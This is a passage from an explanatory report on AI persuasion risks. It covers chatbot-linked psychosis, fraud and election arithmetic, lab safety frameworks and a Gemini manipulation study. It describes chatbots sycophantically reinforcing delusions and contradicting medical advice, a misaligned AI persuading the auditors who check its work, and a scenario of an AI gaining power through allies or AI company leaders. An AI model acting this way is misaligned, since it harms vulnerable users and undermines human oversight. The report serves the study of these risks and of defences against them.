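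Medical records give a better idea of frequency. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care and classified 28 as having "AI psychosis", or about one patient in 7,700. Another 28 had psychotic symptoms that involved AI only as a subject. The true number is probably higher, since doctors don't always ask about chatbots and many people never see a doctor. But nothing in the records suggests that AI psychosis is common, even among psychiatric patients.

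### The chatbot's part and the user's

Some of these people would have become ill anyway. If 25 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users will develop it each year even if chatbots have no effect, and many of them will talk to a chatbot about their delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that case reports can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

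Individual cases often have possible causes other than the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania it attributes to drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may have worsened his illness without starting it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It gave her false information about a boy's feelings for her and suggested that she had supernatural powers. But when her parents brought her to the hospital, she also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, which might point to a physical illness.

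*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's vulnerability and way of using a chatbot interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors. If so, both sets of factors may be necessary, and there may be no single answer to whether the person or the chatbot was responsible.

Users don't have to be vulnerable to be misled, at least in theory. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that agrees too readily can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that he has made a great discovery in physics. He believes that a chatbot is four times as likely to endorse a new argument for a true theory as for a false one, and he treats each endorsement as separate evidence. After three endorsements he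 will be 39% sure, and after five he will be 91% sure. But if the chatbot endorses everything, its endorsements aren't evidence for his theory, and he should still be only 1% sure.

His arithmetic is fine, but he is wrong about how the chatbot chooses what to say, like the judge who didn't know that the prosecutor had run 20 tests. A friend who knew some physics could correct him in an afternoon, but someone who talks only to the chatbot might never find out about the mistake.

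The delusion cases are also very different from the hidden arguments about UBI, in which the AI tried to move people away from their existing views. A sycophantic chatbot mostly follows the user. The user may bring a hope or a suspicion, the chatbot elaborates on it, and each reply encourages the next step. Some people can evidently end up very far from their original beliefs this way, but the chatbot didn't choose where they ended up. Leading a particular person to a belief chosen in advance would be harder, because the AI would sometimes have to disagree with him and still keep him talking.

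## What the limits mean for manipulation risks

How well a ceiling on persuasion protects people depends on whom a manipulator needs to persuade. A scammer can take money from anyone who falls for the scam, but a thief who needs one particular bank manager's signature has to persuade that manager. A political campaign doesn't need any particular voter, but it has to persuade thousands of them.

### Fraud and the arithmetic of many attempts

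Suppose a scammer has a 1% chance of fooling each person he contacts, and he contacts 500 people. If the attempts are independent, his chance of fooling at least one person is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

Suppose a scammer contacts 500 people and has a 1% chance of fooling each one. On average he will fool five, and he has a 99% chance of fooling at least one. Doubling his success rate would double his expected number of victims but barely raise his chance of fooling at least one. A scammer who is three times as persuasive but has time for only 20 people has a 46% chance of fooling anyone. So even if no AI ever becomes much more persuasive than a competent human con artist, AI could still greatly increase fraud by contacting far more people.

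Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human workers has historically held back scams and disinformation, and AI removes that limit. But scammers still have to reach people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a scam, "Date Bait", in which targeted social media advertisements seem to have been key to getting people to engage. In an operation it calls "Fish Food", some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. Social media companies might therefore do more good by refusing the advertisements and closing the accounts than anyone could by making the messages less convincing.

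Attempts on people in the same company are often not independent. If all 500 messages rely on the same gap in its payment rules, and there is a 1% chance that the gap exists, the scammer's chance of success is only 1%. Employees also warn one another. Suppose each has a 1% chance of falling for the scam and a 5% chance of reporting it, and the first report ends it. The chance that someone falls for it before anyone reports it is then

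1 ÷ (1 + 5) ≈ 17%

This figure stays the same no matter how many more employees the scammer writes to. Skill matters again here, because an AI that fooled 2% of employees would raise the figure to 29%, and so would one that fooled only 1% but aroused half as much suspicion.

### Elections and the size of the margin

A shift of one percentage point can change the outcome of only a close election. If one voter in 100 switches from candidate B to candidate A, the margin moves two points toward A. That is enough to reverse a 49.5% to 50.5% loss for A, but not a 45% to 55% loss. If the messages that caused the shift reach only a tenth of voters, the average shift is 0.1 points, which can reverse only margins below 0.2 points.

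A scammer can always look for new targets, but a campaign has a limited number of voters, so it may need skill as well as volume. A candidate who is 10,000 votes behind among a million voters needs 5,001 people to switch. If one conversation in 20 changed a vote, as in the earlier cost estimates for a policy question, that would take about 100,000 conversations. If only one contact in 800 did, the best guess for late contact in American general elections, it would take about four million, or four for every voter.

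AI can persuade many people on policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. If every voter had such a conversation just before a referendum, it could overturn a large majority. The main protections are that few voters would agree to the conversation, that the effect mostly fades, and that party loyalty makes people harder to persuade in elections between candidates.

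Opponents can use AI too, and two equally good persuaders arguing opposite sides to the same voters might roughly cancel each other out. The greater danger is therefore that only one side has the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented human advocates.

### One powerful decision-maker

The listener ceiling matters most when someone wants to influence a particular minister or chief executive, because they can't make up for failure by trying 500 other people. Nobody knows how high that ceiling is for a person an AI has studied for months. The experiments mostly tested strangers in conversations of about ten minutes, with nothing important at stake.

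An official who knows how often requests are honest and checks the evidence herself is hard to mislead often. Rules can add to that protection. Suppose two officials must both approve a payment, and each has a 1% chance of approving a fraudulent one. If they judge independently, both will approve only one fraudulent request in 10,000. If the second official trusts the first, both will approve one in 100.

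An AI that already works for a decision-maker may be a greater risk than an outside persuader. It might have been right about hundreds of small matters, and it would summarize the documents she has no time to read. She may be tempted to defer to such a competent adviser, and a limit on how far arguments can move her won't protect her once she stops asking for them. Some people reasonably object that this deference has little to do with persuasion, but it is still dangerous.

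### Users who depend on a chatbot

The medium ceiling is also much higher for someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day. A persuader with a year would not need to fit the case into 14 minutes, and could wait for a day when the user was lonely or had just lost a job. The company spends nothing extra to find such users, because they come to the chatbot themselves.

We can learn little about the risk of manipulation from average effects. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would follow its advice on almost anything. Those 10,000 people might be enough to cause serious trouble, but a trial with 3,000 participants would probably include none of them.

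It isn't clear how much a company could gain from such devotion, since steering people toward a goal it has chosen is harder than encouraging hopes and fears they already have. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings their study of manipulation did not cover.

### People who check an AI's work

People have to check the code, research and safety evidence that AI systems produce. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use persuasion on the people who audit it. A checker who reads only the AI's own account of its work sees only the evidence the AI selected. The checker may also miss false claims, since participants in the debate experiments could barely tell when their partner had made them.

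A checker who runs her own tests is much safer, because eloquence can't change a test's result. She also needs to choose which parts to inspect herself, so that the AI can't steer her toward the parts that work.

The checkers can benefit when an AI makes many attempts. Suppose each piece of bad work has a 90% chance of getting past them. The chance that 50 pieces all get through is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and catching one is enough to show that something is wrong. But this won't help if a single piece can do irreversible damage, or if the AI can persuade the checkers that the piece they caught was an innocent mistake.

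### Whoever controls a popular model

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began putting claims about a so-called "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites this as an example of what people fear the companies that control chatbots might do. These companies reach far more people than any campaign, but their users mostly want to talk about something else, which is one reason the hidden arguments about universal basic income in the study had so little effect.

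The same researchers also tested what happens when the subject does come up. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was randomly instructed either to present a more positive view of social media or to be balanced. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about UBI, and almost half the effect of one open conversation.

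A company therefore seems to have the most influence over questions people already bring to its chatbot, such as which phone to buy or whether a news story is true. A ceiling on persuasive skill offers little protection there, because the user has asked for advice and expects to rely on it. Users could protect themselves better by comparing answers from rival companies' chatbots, and outsiders could help by regularly testing chatbots for slant.

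### Whether a small advantage would be enough

According to the argument described earlier, an AI only slightly more persuasive than past dictators could gain power by backing many ambitious people at once. Like Lenin, it could fail for years until a war or economic crisis gave it an opening. Or it could concentrate on the few people who run AI companies. These companies' chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people and write software that runs almost everywhere, so anyone who controlled one would have enormous influence.

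This argument holds even if the listener ceiling is low, because the AI would be looking for people who are already willing. But making many attempts helps less with seizing power than with fraud. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of becoming dictator, at least one would almost certainly succeed. In reality, only one person at a time can rule a country, so every ally the AI backed there would reduce the others' chances.

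One reply is that societies adapt. Unlike software with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, people who notice something strange talk about it, become suspicious and change the rules. Such reactions have often kept would-be rulers from taking power, though revolutions show that they sometimes fail. An AI might also act faster than institutions can respond, especially if new technology had already put many people out of work.

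Another reply is that rivals would use the same tools. If every politician had an equally persuasive AI, none would gain an advantage from it, and power might even spread more widely as more people learned to compete for it. But this depends on equal access, and the most capable models need so much computing power that a few companies could keep the most persuasive ones for themselves.

It is also unclear what the AI would do with its influence if it still needed people to run the power stations. Supporters of the argument reply that it could persuade people to build robots to do that work. This would take years, giving the public and rival governments time to object.

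The argument shows that a low ceiling on what one conversation can achieve does not guarantee safety. It is less convincing on whether a slight advantage would reliably lead to power, because most people who seek absolute power fail, including many very persuasive ones. AI's present advantage also comes largely from writing more and faster than people can, which would be little help to an ally who has to win over a room full of generals.

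### Calm about today's chatbots, and its limits

The best evidence against alarm is that chatbots seldom get a chance to persuade people in ordinary use. Even on universal basic income, a topic that comes up easily, many people assigned to hidden persuasion never encountered the argument. The researchers conclude that a company would have to argue openly to have much effect, and that regulators could control open persuasion more easily than hidden persuasion.

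However, people are still working out what to use AI for, and that experiment measured how they used one chatbot in the summer of 2026. An assistant that chose its user's news or drafted her replies to friends could try to persuade her even if she never brought up a topic like taxes. Trust may also grow. During the first four weeks, before any hidden persuasion about UBI, participants' trust in the researchers' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. But people might also learn to discount what a chatbot tells them, as they have with advertisements. The experiment is a good guide to the present risk from hidden political persuasion, but a much poorer guide to the risk in five years.

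### Google DeepMind's threshold and human study

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). These levels are thresholds of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The new one covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). That definition sets no minimum size for a substantial change. Version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 17, 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), still lists manipulation as a misuse risk, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory".

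Akbulut and colleagues, who work at the company, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each country they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. In the policy studies, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they compared two invented food supplements.

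Participants first gave their view on a 0–100 scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Some read a set of cards that favored one side.
- Some talked for at least five turns to an AI with a hidden goal, which had instructions not to deceive them or make things up.
- Some talked to an AI with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

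The table shows how many of the people who started out on the other side switched, calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI told to manipulate did better than the cards in all three subjects. The other AI did better than the cards on policy and finance, but its result on health could easily be due to chance. Because the cards also argued for one side, these comparisons understate how much the AI would move people who had heard no argument.

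The researchers also gave people a chance to act. In the finance studies, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative AI staked bonus money on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the policy studies, the AI persuaded more people to sign a petition but had no clear effect on donations. In the health studies, it had no clear effect on what people did.

Manipulative techniques added surprisingly little persuasive power in the policy studies. The AI told to use them did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other AI, but the two were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while blaming other groups and casting doubt on institutions such as the media were associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, and an AI may be more likely to appeal to fear when someone is already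 resisting.

Manipulation through medical advice remains a concern despite the health results. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were more persuasive than the cards on other subjects. Gemini's safety training may have made it stick closely to its script, and participants found it repetitive. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

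The study tested Gemini's skill at manipulation in a single conversation. It didn't measure how many people would have such a conversation, and for ethical reasons the researchers couldn't let anyone come to serious harm. They also didn't test highly personalized manipulation or the use of AI to write propaganda. The study had no human persuaders for comparison, so it can't show whether Gemini's manipulation was superhuman.

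### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion before release. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it decides whether a model is safe and what safeguards the model needs. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, after its recent models had reached "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

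OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the company's rules for model behavior. The October 2025 version says OpenAI won't allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation with its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that these "red line" principles are unchanged in the version published in October 2026.

Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion from the framework the big change he was "definitely not okay with". His review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, describes OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and predicts that the threat won't stay that way. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe took a more neutral view in Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

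Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It divides the other three, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, into tiers of ability. For manipulation, it sets no tiers and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

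Monitoring after release makes sense for propaganda campaigns, since nobody can measure how many people a campaign will reach before it starts. It makes less sense for an AI that might persuade one powerful person in private, because monitoring might not detect this. It would also come too late if the AI misled OpenAI's own staff before release.

These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing version on September 1.

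### The European Union's harm test

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits "subliminal techniques" and exploiting people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that exploited a confused pensioner to empty her bank account would be a clear case. The ban would be harder to apply to a chatbot that slightly shifted the opinions of millions of people without harming any of them much.

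Akbulut and colleagues recognize this problem and note that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. They also argue that developers need to look at a model's methods before release, when there are no victims yet. But their results make that harder, because the AI that used manipulative techniques more often wasn't consistently more effective.

A model could therefore be acceptable under one of these approaches and not under another. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns skill, the EU's ban depends on harm, and OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring how people use its models. None of them limits reach, which matters most for fraud.

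### Labels, practice and procedures

"Made by AI" labels probably give little protection against persuasion. In the open conversation about UBI, people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed many of their minds. Warnings about personalized ads didn't remove the ads' advantage either. Labels may still be useful for other reasons, such as letting people avoid AI content, but scammers won't use them.

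Practice may help more, at least when people quickly find out they were wrong, as the quiz takers in the earlier experiment with Claude apparently did. Voters rarely get such clear feedback. For example, someone who accepts a false claim about a tax may never learn that it was false.

Even good training has a limited effect against large numbers of attempts. For the scammer with 500 targets and a 1% chance of fooling each, different defenses would have these results:

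| Defense | Chance of at least one success | Average number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 5 |
| Training that halves each person's risk | 92% | 2.5 |
| A filter that blocks 90% of messages | 39% | 0.5 |
| A filter that blocks 99% of messages | 5% | 0.05 |

The training is still worthwhile because it prevents half the losses, but a company that can't tolerate even one successful scam needs another defense. A filter does better, though a scammer who can send messages for almost nothing could respond to the 90% filter by sending ten times as many. Employee reports don't have this weakness if the first one stops the whole campaign, because extra messages also give employees more chances to report it. Making reporting easy and not punishing false alarms therefore helps.

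For a single important decision, the best defense is a check that the persuader can't influence. An employee who gets an urgent request from her boss to transfer money can call him back on a number she already has. This works however convincing the request was, as long as she makes the call. A skilled persuader would try to talk her out of it, perhaps by saying there is no time, so she should not be allowed to skip the call on her own.
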